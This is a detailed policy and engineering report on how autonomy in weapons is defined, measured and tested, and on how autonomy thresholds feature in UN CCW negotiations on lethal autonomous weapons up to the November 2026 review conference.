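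J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job. A gun that scans the sky all day and fires for three seconds is rather similar. Applied literally, the standard could put Phalanx at level 0, the same level as a rifle.

The laws of war require attackers to judge, for each attack, whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A manufacturer assigns a level once, for every use of the feature, so attackers can't make either judgment from the level. A design domain isn't enough either, because it might show that munition B works over farmland in summer, but not whether a school stands next to a particular radar tonight.

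Commanders therefore need to set narrower limits for each mission, inside the domain that the designers tested. If munition A's area contains two possible radar sites, planners can look at the buildings around both before launch. They could not do this for munition B's 20,000 square kilometers over six hours, when mobile radars may appear anywhere. Each munition makes only one attack, but B's commander would be approving an attack on a target nobody had yet seen, in surroundings nobody had checked.

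### Borrowing the domain without the levels

Armies can use J3016's concept of an operational design domain without its levels. SAE treats the two as conceptually independent and combined them only for simplicity. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) deals with domains separately, providing a framework and vocabulary for describing the conditions in which an automated car works. A version for weapons would need terms for jamming, decoys, civilian activity and types of target, which carmakers had little reason to define.

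Aegis crews already enter doctrine statements that are in effect small operational design domains for automatic fire. Diplomats have written similar limits on area, time and target into draft treaty texts. A domain also supplies the context that the Defense Science Board found missing from level scales.

In Iraq, crews used Patriot's automatic mode among coalition aircraft, although its logic came from Safeguard, whose designers had expected few friendly aircraft near the target. The division of work between crew and computer was much the same in both systems, so an automation level would not have revealed the problem. A written operating domain specifying few friendly aircraft nearby would have revealed it, but would have helped only if commanders had been willing to act on it.

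Without levels, officials might treat a narrow domain as a substitute for human judgment. A munition confined to one square kilometer can still hit the wrong vehicle there. The description of a weapon should therefore also state whether a person approves each target, whether anyone can abort the attack, and what happens if the link fails. These facts concern separate functions and do not need to be combined into a number.

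Secrecy is a harder problem. Passengers are safer when a car company publishes its system's domain, but an army that publishes the signals its munition recognizes and the jamming it can tolerate tells the enemy how to evade the munition. Commanders and military lawyers can have the full description, but outsiders will probably see only a coarse version, such as a maximum flight time and a promise to attack only military radars.

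## Measuring and testing autonomy, 2007 to 2026

Carmakers assign their own levels under J3016, but several engineers have tried to measure how autonomous a machine is. Military testers must separately determine whether the machine does its job reliably when people leave it alone. A patrol robot that completes its route every night without help is very independent, but it is useless as a guard if it never notices an intruder.

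### Passing for a pilot

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Larry Young, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, suggested a version for uncrewed aircraft in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"* (2007). His proposal was theoretical.

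In the simplest version, pilots and drone operators watch an aircraft carry out tasks such as hovering, landing and flying a slalom. People fly half of the tasks and software flies the rest, but the observers don't know which. They rate each task 1 if it looks semi-autonomous, 2 if it looks fully autonomous, 3 if they think an inexperienced pilot is flying and 4 if they think an experienced one is. The software's score uses only the ratings of tasks it flew. In two more elaborate versions, the observers first fly the aircraft or also judge a standard benchmark aircraft, so that a clumsy airframe does not count against the software.

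Asking observers to tell software from a human pilot rewards imitation. Young expected observers to recognize software by its faults, such as slow or jerky maneuvers, but inhuman precision could also give it away. A designer might then raise the score by making the aircraft wobble slightly.

Young's fourth version avoids the problem by comparing results. Software and human pilots fly the same set of simulated missions in the same aircraft, and the tester calculates:

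score = (1 + level) × c × (1 − e^(−d × machine success ÷ human success))

The level ranges from 0 to 5 depending on how much hands-on time the aircraft needs from its operator. The tester chooses the constants c and d. As the machine's success rate rises relative to the pilots', the last bracketed term approaches 1, so the score levels off.

Suppose c is 5/3, which makes the highest possible score 10, and d is 1. Human pilots find a hidden rocket launcher in 80 percent of missions. A level 3 drone finds it in 90 percent and scores about 4.5, while a level 5 drone finds it in only 60 percent and scores about 5.3. The level 5 drone scores higher despite doing worse than the pilots, because the formula multiplies autonomy by success. The success rates are a better guide to whether to trust a drone, but the final score doesn't show them.

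As a safeguard, Young's procedure requires testers to lower the drone's stated level or discard some of the missions if operators intervene more than that level allows. He also advised looking at the two success rates separately, because if both are poor, the aircraft may be unsuitable for the mission.

### Scoring a drone before its mission

NIST's ALFUS framework scores a machine on a particular mission in a particular environment. Phillip Durst and Wendell Gray, of the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, wanted a score that did not depend on either, which they called non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP). *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) proposed one for ground vehicles, and *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) described a version for uncrewed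 systems in general.

NCAP divides a machine's work into perception, modeling, planning and execution, and gives the machine a level from 0 to 3. A drone at level 0 has cameras but builds no model from their data, so a person flies it. At level 1 it builds a model, for example by detecting an object. At level 2 it plans routes but needs a person to choose one, and at level 3 it carries out its plan without help. A second score rates the quality of the components.

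In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) applied NCAP to seven small drones. For the component score they used ten features, including flight time, camera resolution, weight, speed and the number of preprogrammed behaviors. They combined these in several ways and got different rankings. The table shows three of them. The "z-score" method adds up how far each drone is from the average on each feature, while the "product" method multiplies the features together.

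| Drone | NCAP level | Component rank: z-score, equal weights | Component rank: product, equal weights | Component rank: product, weights chosen by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Hertel and colleagues preferred the product because changing the units, such as from meters to feet, does not affect the ranking. The ranking still depends on the weights, and Drone G fell from third to sixth when the researchers gave more weight to sensors and preprogrammed behaviors.

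The original method adds the level to the component score, which causes more trouble because the ranking then depends on how the features are scaled. With the equal-weight product, drone F gets 0 + 3.81 and drone B gets 1 + 2.29, so F ranks higher even though B models its surroundings and F doesn't. If each feature is instead divided by the highest value among the seven drones, F gets 0.39 and B gets 1.17, so B ranks higher. Hertel and colleagues therefore plotted the level and the component score on separate axes. This is better practice, though battery life arguably doesn't belong in a measure of autonomy.

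NCAP is useful to a buyer comparing drones before deciding where to send them, but a drone that carries out a plan alone gets the same level whether the plan is good or bad. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014) introduced a separate number, mission performance potential, which predicts how well a machine will do on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. It used a target-tracking drone as its example and compared the prediction with field tests. According to *Autonomy levels*, a RoboticLab teaching page, the model assumes that performance may drop as autonomy rises and that the same machine may do well on one mission and badly on another.

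### Goals and uncertainty

The control engineer Panos Antsaklis gives a more abstract definition in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020). He calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve all the goals despite all the uncertainties and without outside help. By this definition, a car crossing a city needs much more autonomy than an airport train travelling the same distance on an enclosed track, because the car reaches the same goal under more uncertainty.

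He expresses the level of autonomy as a measure of the goals multiplied by a measure of the uncertainties, or alternatively as the measure of the goals divided by a measure of the outside intervention the system needs. He illustrates both formulas with the levels of driving automation, giving every car a goal score of 10 and assigning the other values himself. For intervention he tries two sets of values, one that mirrors the uncertainty scores and one that falls in even steps.

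| Driving level | Uncertainty score | Goals × uncertainty | Intervention score, even steps | Goals ÷ intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car therefore scores 80 or 5, depending on which table an engineer fills in. Until somebody finds a way to measure goals and uncertainties, the formula only turns judgments into numbers.

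The definition works better without the arithmetic. If two drones can find a truck in clear weather but only one can find it in snow, the one that can is more autonomous for this goal. If one can handle snow and the other can handle jamming, neither ranks above the other, and the buyer has to decide which ability matters more.

Antsaklis also allows a goal to include a probability, such as succeeding 95 percent of the time. Claiming that a system is autonomous with respect to such a goal also means claiming that it is reliable, which requires testing.

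### What testers lacked in 2012

The armed forces usually test a weapon in two stages. Engineers run developmental tests while designing it, and then ordinary military users try it under realistic conditions in operational tests. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that no autonomous uncrewed system had formally completed operational testing before the services sent it into the field.

The usual methods also suited these machines poorly. Testers would repeat a procedure, measure the response and compare it with a written specification. That works for a bomb rack, which should do the same thing every time. A drone that plans its own route may respond differently to a small change in the wind, and several different responses may be acceptable. The board wanted testers to judge whether the machine achieved the mission, and to predict its decisions with models that stated their own uncertainty.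 It gave the example of IBM's Watson, which presented a confidence level with its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

Safety rules on test ranges made autonomy harder to test. Range staff typically confined an uncrewed vehicle to an area based on a scripted path. If it left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. A drone that flew around a storm, as its designers intended, might therefore be destroyed. Ranges had a more flexible method for long-range missiles, based on calculated risk, but it required a good model of how the vehicle would behave. Testers had to fly the vehicle to build that model, but they could not fly it freely until the model was ready.

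The board also listed other gaps, including in methods for measuring an operator's trust, instruments for checking what a vehicle had sensed against what was really there, and position tracking for tests without satellite navigation.

### 17,940 trials

Even with better test ranges, testers would need many trials to demonstrate high reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone correctly handles at least 99 percent of its targets, the Army would need at least 299 trials, even if the drone never failed. A drone that was exactly 99 percent reliable would have a 4.95 percent chance (0.99^299) of succeeding 299 times in a row, and a less reliable drone would have a smaller chance. With 298 trials, the chance would still be slightly above the 5 percent limit.

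That result applies only to the conditions tested. The drone might have three operating modes: one that waits for approval, one that allows a veto and one that attacks alone. The Army might plan to use it in four settings (open country, forest, villages and snow) against five classes of target. Repeating the test for all 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations would take 60 × 299 = 17,940 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, this would take almost five years, and if the drone destroys itself on impact, it would use up 17,940 drones.

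Even a drone with a true reliability of 99.9 percent would probably fail. Its chance of getting through one set of 299 trials without a failure would be 74 percent, but its chance of getting through all 60 sets would be about one in 60 million. Testers can plan for some failures, but allowing one failure in a set raises the number of trials from 299 to 473.

A single set of 299 trials spread over the 60 combinations, with about five in each, would support the overall claim for an equal mixture of the combinations but could hide a serious weakness in one of them. A drone that worked perfectly in 59 combinations and failed 60 percent of the time in the other would still be 99 percent reliable overall. Five successes in a row support a claim of only 55 percent reliability for a single combination.

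Testers can run fewer tests by assuming that failures come from pairs of conditions, such as a certain target in snow. Twenty well-chosen combinations cover every pairing between any two of mode, setting and target class. This is a good way to look for faults, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred flights over the same road on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, and an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested. Even 99 percent is not always good enough, since it would mean ten mistakes a week among 1,000 vehicles on the forest roads.

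### What the Pentagon requires now

Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Pentagon's manuals set requirements for programs and its guidebooks add detail. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which covers operational testing, took effect on 9 December 2024.

The manual separates the data used for development from the data used to judge the result. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on a second and share a third set with the testers. Testers also need an independent set that has no examples in common with the others and that developers never see. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include situations unlike those in training. A drone trained on summer pictures, for example, should be tested on snowy scenes before it is used in combat. The independent set is withheld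 because developers who know the test pictures can, even unintentionally, build a model that does well on those pictures and poorly on others.

Testers must also examine the model inside the complete weapon, with its crew. They evaluate workload, response time, ease of use and how often the system does something it was not told to do. Such tests could have revealed before 2003 that Patriot's misclassifications were going uncaught. Programs may still obtain approved exceptions to the manual.

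The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It would cover an image recognizer but not a drone that had learned tactics through reinforcement learning in a simulator.

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025 for the earlier, developmental stage of testing. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February, and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The September guidebook is advice, not a directive. It covers machines that act physically and independently, but excludes aids that only advise people, such as software that suggests targets to an officer.

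Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and instruments that record how the software reaches its decisions. It also recommends runtime assurance, which typically means that a simpler program monitors the main software and takes over if it is about to break a limit. This monitor can keep a drone inside its search area even if testers don't fully understand the main software, but it cannot easily determine whether a truck is a launcher. Testers can also certify a system for particular tasks, which fits the Defense Science Board's view that autonomy is a property of functions.

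Several problems the board complained about remain. According to the guidebook, requirements are often vague or untestable, and the performance of "black box" components in untested situations is unknown. The guidebook also describes the Pentagon's models and measures for teams of people and machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature", 13 years after the board asked for better ones.

### What simulation can replace

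The guidebook recommends extensive simulation, because a computer can run 17,940 trials overnight. Simulation is also the only reasonable way to repeat some situations, such as a school bus stopping beside the target one second before impact. Testers can search thousands of simulated combinations for the few that cause trouble, then use their live flights to test those. Young noted that simulations of whole missions can use a crude model of the aircraft, as long as the tasks and surroundings are realistic.

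A million simulated successes in snow show only that the software works in snow as the programmer modeled it. If the programmer forgot that wet snow sticks to the lens, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Simulated trials are evidence about the real drone only to the extent that the simulator matches reality, and checking that takes live flights. Twenty live successes support a claim of only 86 percent reliability, so they cannot confirm a simulator's figure of 99 percent.

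Engineers can learn more from each flight by comparing its details with the simulator's predictions, instead of only whether it succeeded. If the simulator correctly predicts the distance at which the drone first recognizes the target, and how its confidence changes as it approaches, 20 flights are much stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate. Engineers can also check the simulated camera, radar and weather separately against other measurements. Human behavior is harder to simulate, which is why the Pentagon combines live tests with virtual ones, in which real operators use simulated equipment.

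### After a software update

The Defense Science Board wanted the services to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, so that any contractor could improve it without building a new aircraft. Separate purchasing makes updates easier, but it also makes old test results less dependable, because each trial tests only one version of the software. If the Army repeated all 17,940 trials after each monthly update, it would need more than 215,000 a year.

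How much of the earlier test evidence remains valid after an update depends on what changed. If engineers can show that the update affects only the recognition of launchers in snow, they need to retest only that target and setting in three modes, which takes 897 trials. Showing this is easier with conventional code, where programmers can isolate the critical parts. Retraining a neural network to recognize launchers in snow may also change how it recognizes lorries in summer. The 2024 manual warns that training the same model twice on the same data can produce different results, and that compressing a model to fit on another computer may also affect it.

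Testers can cheaply run the new version on recordings from earlier trials, and any failure on a case the old version handled correctly is a warning. But recordings cannot show how the drone would have flown if it had made a different decision early on. The withheld data also become a weaker test with repeated use. If developers learn their score after each update and keep only the changes that raise it, they gradually fit the model to pictures they have never seen. The manual calls for this independent set to grow over time, which helps if the new examples differ from the old ones.

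Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, urged the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life, not as a single event. The manual likewise requires testing to keep pace with development and continue after a system enters service. Test results can become outdated even if the software stays the same, because an enemy can cover a launcher with a tarpaulin, changing how it looks. Field records can reveal this, but only if someone later finds out what the drone hit.

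## Autonomy levels as legal thresholds, 2013 to 2026

An army can learn from tests how often a drone attacks the wrong truck, but governments that want a treaty must also agree on which drones, and which uses of them, to allow. They do this by setting a threshold. A state that crosses it faces either a ban or duties beyond the ordinary laws of war, such as limits on where it may use the weapon.

If states set the threshold low enough to cover missile defenses that navies have relied on since the 1980s, the owners of those defenses will refuse to sign a treaty, but a high threshold would cover only machines that nobody has built. Many governments therefore want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, reports that the UN General Assembly mentioned this "two-tiered" approach in a resolution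 of December 2024. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

### Four ways to draw the line

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have proposed four main kinds of threshold: a numbered level, "full" autonomy, a list of functions that a machine performs alone, and a required kind of human control. The table applies versions of each to a Phalanx gun whose crew can abort its fire, a radar-seeking munition with no link to its operator, and a drone that identifies rocket launchers by itself but waits for approval to strike. On Sharkey's list, the gun is at level 4, the munition at level 5 and the drone at level 3.

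| Where the line falls | Covers the gun? | Covers the munition? | Covers the drone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's level 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Level 4 and above | Yes | Yes | No |
| Level 3 and above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Full" autonomy: nobody can intervene | No | Yes | No |
| "Full" autonomy: the machine understands a commander's intent | No | No | No |
| Selects and engages targets without a person | Yes | Yes | No |
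| Lacks the required human control | Probably not | Depends on area, time and targets | Depends on what the operator knows |

Moving a legal threshold by one level changes the status of a whole group of weapons. Sharkey's 2018 verdicts set the threshold at level 3, which rules out all three. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules avoid a single threshold by allowing less human control only in agreed circumstances, such as missile defense.

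Whether a threshold set at "full" autonomy covers a weapon depends on who defines "full". Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". None of the three weapons can do that. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this definition moves autonomous weapons into an undetermined future, and a House of Lords committee called it "out of step" with the usual international one. A government that uses it can promise never to build an autonomous weapon and still buy munitions that pick their own targets. If "full" means that nobody can intervene, the threshold covers the munition, but its makers could escape the rule by adding a radio for calling off the attack, even if they expect the enemy to jam it.

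The Pentagon, the Red Cross and campaign groups all define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Even a crude munition meets this definition if it performs both functions on its own. The definition also covers guns that do so, and states that want to keep such guns need an exemption or a rule that allows them under conditions. If identifying a target were enough, the definition would also cover drones that only identify targets and software that labels vehicles for an analyst.

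The choice of target matters in particular because the laws of war require attackers to verify that what they attack is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon selects, so a commander cannot complete it when activating the weapon. Planners can learn which missile radars operate in the munition's area and know that such radars are military. But only the munition selects the one it will destroy, and nobody can then check whether the signal comes from a missile battery or from something that resembles one. The drone's operator can make that check if the pictures are good enough.

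A drone can also formally satisfy a functions test with a single keypress by its operator. One draft in the UN talks would have covered weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation", wording that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, considered useful. That wording might have covered a drone whose operator approves a map symbol every ten seconds. Some delegations objected to the draft, and the phrase does not appear in the December 2025 version.

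**Required human control.** A treaty can also specify what people must do without defining autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this is easier to negotiate than the exact boundary between automation and autonomy, partly because the phrase "human control" is vague enough for governments with different views to accept. In 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico called for bans on weapons that lacked human control, left nobody responsible, or were too complex for a person to understand, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The drone can fail this kind of test if its operator sees only a symbol, while the gun can pass because its crew can predict what it will shoot at. The weakness of the test is that governments can agree on its wording and still disagree about which weapons pass.

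### Arguments about numbered levels

The best argument for using autonomy levels as legal thresholds is that they allow more than two categories. A functions test puts the gun and the munition in the same class, although a crew can stop the gun and nobody can stop the munition. With levels, a treaty could ban level 5, allow level 4 only against missiles and shells, and require operators of level 3 weapons to see live video.

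Levels could also give diplomats a shared vocabulary. CNAS (2015) reported that at the 2015 UN meeting, some states thought many existing drones were lethal autonomous weapons, others counted only systems that select and engage targets by themselves, and others only learning machines with human-level cognition. They could not usefully argue about a ban because they were talking about different machines. With a common scale, each state could at least have said at which level a ban should start.

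Patriot moves between Sharkey's levels 3 and 4 when its crew changes the mode. A ban on level 4 would have to apply either to the whole battery, including a mode that meets the rule, or only to the automatic mode, which a crew can select in moments. States would probably grade their own weapons, as carmakers grade their own cars under J3016. The owner of a munition that searches an area for targets could call it level 3 on the grounds that a person approved the area before launch. If negotiators banned only the top level and defined it strictly, the result would be close to the British definition, which covers no weapon in service.

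These objections apply to more than numbered levels. Patriot's mode also determines whether the battery selects and engages targets without a person, and a government can claim "human control" as easily as it can claim level 3. A stronger objection is that a level doesn't specify the area, the time or the type of target, so two very different radar-seeking munitions can share one. Negotiators could write those limits into a treaty beside the level, but the limits would then provide most of the restriction.

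### What inspectors can see

Arms control inspectors usually count objects, as they did with missiles and launchers under American and Russian nuclear treaties. An inspector at a Patriot site could count the launchers but could not tell from them which operating mode the crew had used the night before. In a drone, the human approval step may be a few lines of software that an engineer could remove after the inspectors leave.

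Hardware provides some evidence. A munition that searches for targets and has no radio receiver cannot receive anyone's approval after launch, though the presence of a receiver shows only that approval is possible. Inspectors could also compare the number of attacks with the number of operators. If three operators launched 600 drones in an hour, each had an average of 18 seconds per strike, and a claim that they had studied every target would be hard to believe.

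The Turkish broadcaster A News noted that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Access to the software would help outsiders find out, but governments guard it. In September 2026 Türkiye, which exports armed drones, insisted in Geneva that states should not have to share source code or training data.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of ICRAC, proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. A state would record each engagement, including the data the operator saw, the identity of the person who decided, and the order itself. It could keep the record secret and give a treaty organization only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, but any change to the record would produce a different hash. If the organization later asked about a strike,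 the state would hand over the record, and the organization would recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

The organization could check a random sample of records instead of opening every one. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 engagements in a year, 100 of them without anyone's approval. If inspectors open 300 records at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If they open 30, the chance is only about 26 percent.

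Those figures assume that armies keep honest records. A matching code proves only that nobody changed the file after the army calculated the code. The army could still have invented an approval beforehand or made no record at all. Inspectors could require the code within minutes of each attack, to leave little time for forgery. They could also compare the number of records with wreckage and the enemy's reports. They would still need to see secret sensor data at least occasionally, which states would resist.

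The records would be most useful for the drone. If its software proposed a target at 14:02:10 and the operator approved it at 14:02:12, the operator can't have examined much. Neither an autonomy level nor a hardware inspection can provide that evidence about the quality of the decision. For the munition, the army could record the decision to launch and the limits on the search, but there would be no later human decision to record.

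### The experts' text of September 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met for 30 days to draft "elements" that states might later turn into a treaty or other instrument.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contains no numbered levels and never uses the term "fully autonomous". It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. This definition covers the gun and the munition but not the drone. It also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, which could exempt the gun.

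Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The draft prohibits using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require, or if they are inherently indiscriminate. States may use the rest with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, they should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time or fit it with a self-destruct mechanism. The software should not significantly change the mission parameters without human intervention.

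A munition that briefly searches a small area for one type of military radar could probably meet these conditions, but one that attacks any radar across a whole region for hours probably could not. The draft separates the two by their search limits, which amount to an operational design domain.

The word "meaningful" does not appear. A side event at the August session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. "Context-appropriate" gives governments more discretion than "meaningful", because each can argue that its own context needs less control.

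The experts agreed their final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Before they adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record his understanding of the paragraph that characterizes the weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. The group had considered wording based on purpose and rejected it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

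A capability test removes much of the difficulty with operating modes. Patriot can fire without approval, so it meets the characterization even when its crew is using semi-automatic mode. A state can't exempt it by citing the mode in use. Inspectors don't need to know the mode to decide whether the rules apply, though they would still need to know it to judge whether the crew followed the rules.

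The test is harder to apply to the drone. If its software could attack by itself and the maker has added a step that waits for a keypress, the drone is arguably capable of engaging a target alone. It would then be covered by the rules even if its operator studied every target for an hour. The chair did not say in that statement whether a capability counts if it needs a software update first.

He did explain how much of the choice people can leave to the machine. The paragraph distinguishes a "specific group of targets", determined by the people responsible for the attack, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The salvo that Amoroso and Tamburrini put at level 1, because the pilot chose the line of tanks, apparently falls outside the characterization. It would fall inside if the pilot ordered the same missiles to attack any tank in a valley.

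### What states removed

Other possible thresholds were dropped during the final drafting. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to another automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

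Without those references, the rules mainly cover how states use a weapon. A government could develop an unpredictable weapon and face the main restrictions only when it used the weapon in war. If states had been required to show a weapon was predictable before fielding it, they would have needed the kind of test evidence that the Pentagon's manuals call for, so dropping the word also removed a possible link between the threshold and testing.

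In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed limits that depend on the target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only because of how an army is using them. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying commuters when an autonomous weapon finds it in the afternoon.

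Under the ICRC's rules, the gun would be lawful as long as it shot only at missiles and shells, and the munition would be lawful only if it could tell military radars from civilian ones. A sentry gun that fired at people would be illegal even with a guard watching and ready to stop it, although it would be at the same level as Phalanx on Sharkey's list. The ICRC wanted a stricter rule about people partly because a machine may not recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Another reason was that police forces might acquire these weapons, and international human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

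The experts' text would do little to regulate policing. The chair described its requirement for human control and judgment as a way to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which does not cover peacetime police work.

Governments also read the requirement for human control differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control over a weapon. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The wording states preferred lets them choose their own standard of control, much as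 numbered levels would have let them choose their own label.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts sent their elements to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes their aim as preventing or limiting the ability of machines to kill without human control or accountability. From press reports, their threshold appears to have been human control.

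About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that drew on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one of them could block it under the consensus rule. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. According to A News, the instrument is to address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. None of these accounts mentions levels of autonomy as part of the mandate.

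How precise the threshold has to be depends on the legal form, which is undecided. In a voluntary text, states can accept "context-appropriate" control because interpreting it loosely would not put them in breach. In a binding protocol, a government accused of a violation would want to know exactly what the words required, and its accusers would need evidence of what its operators had done. The December 2025 draft calls for states to conduct their own legal reviews, encourages them to exchange practices, and requires them to have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but it does not provide for inspections or shared records of attacks.
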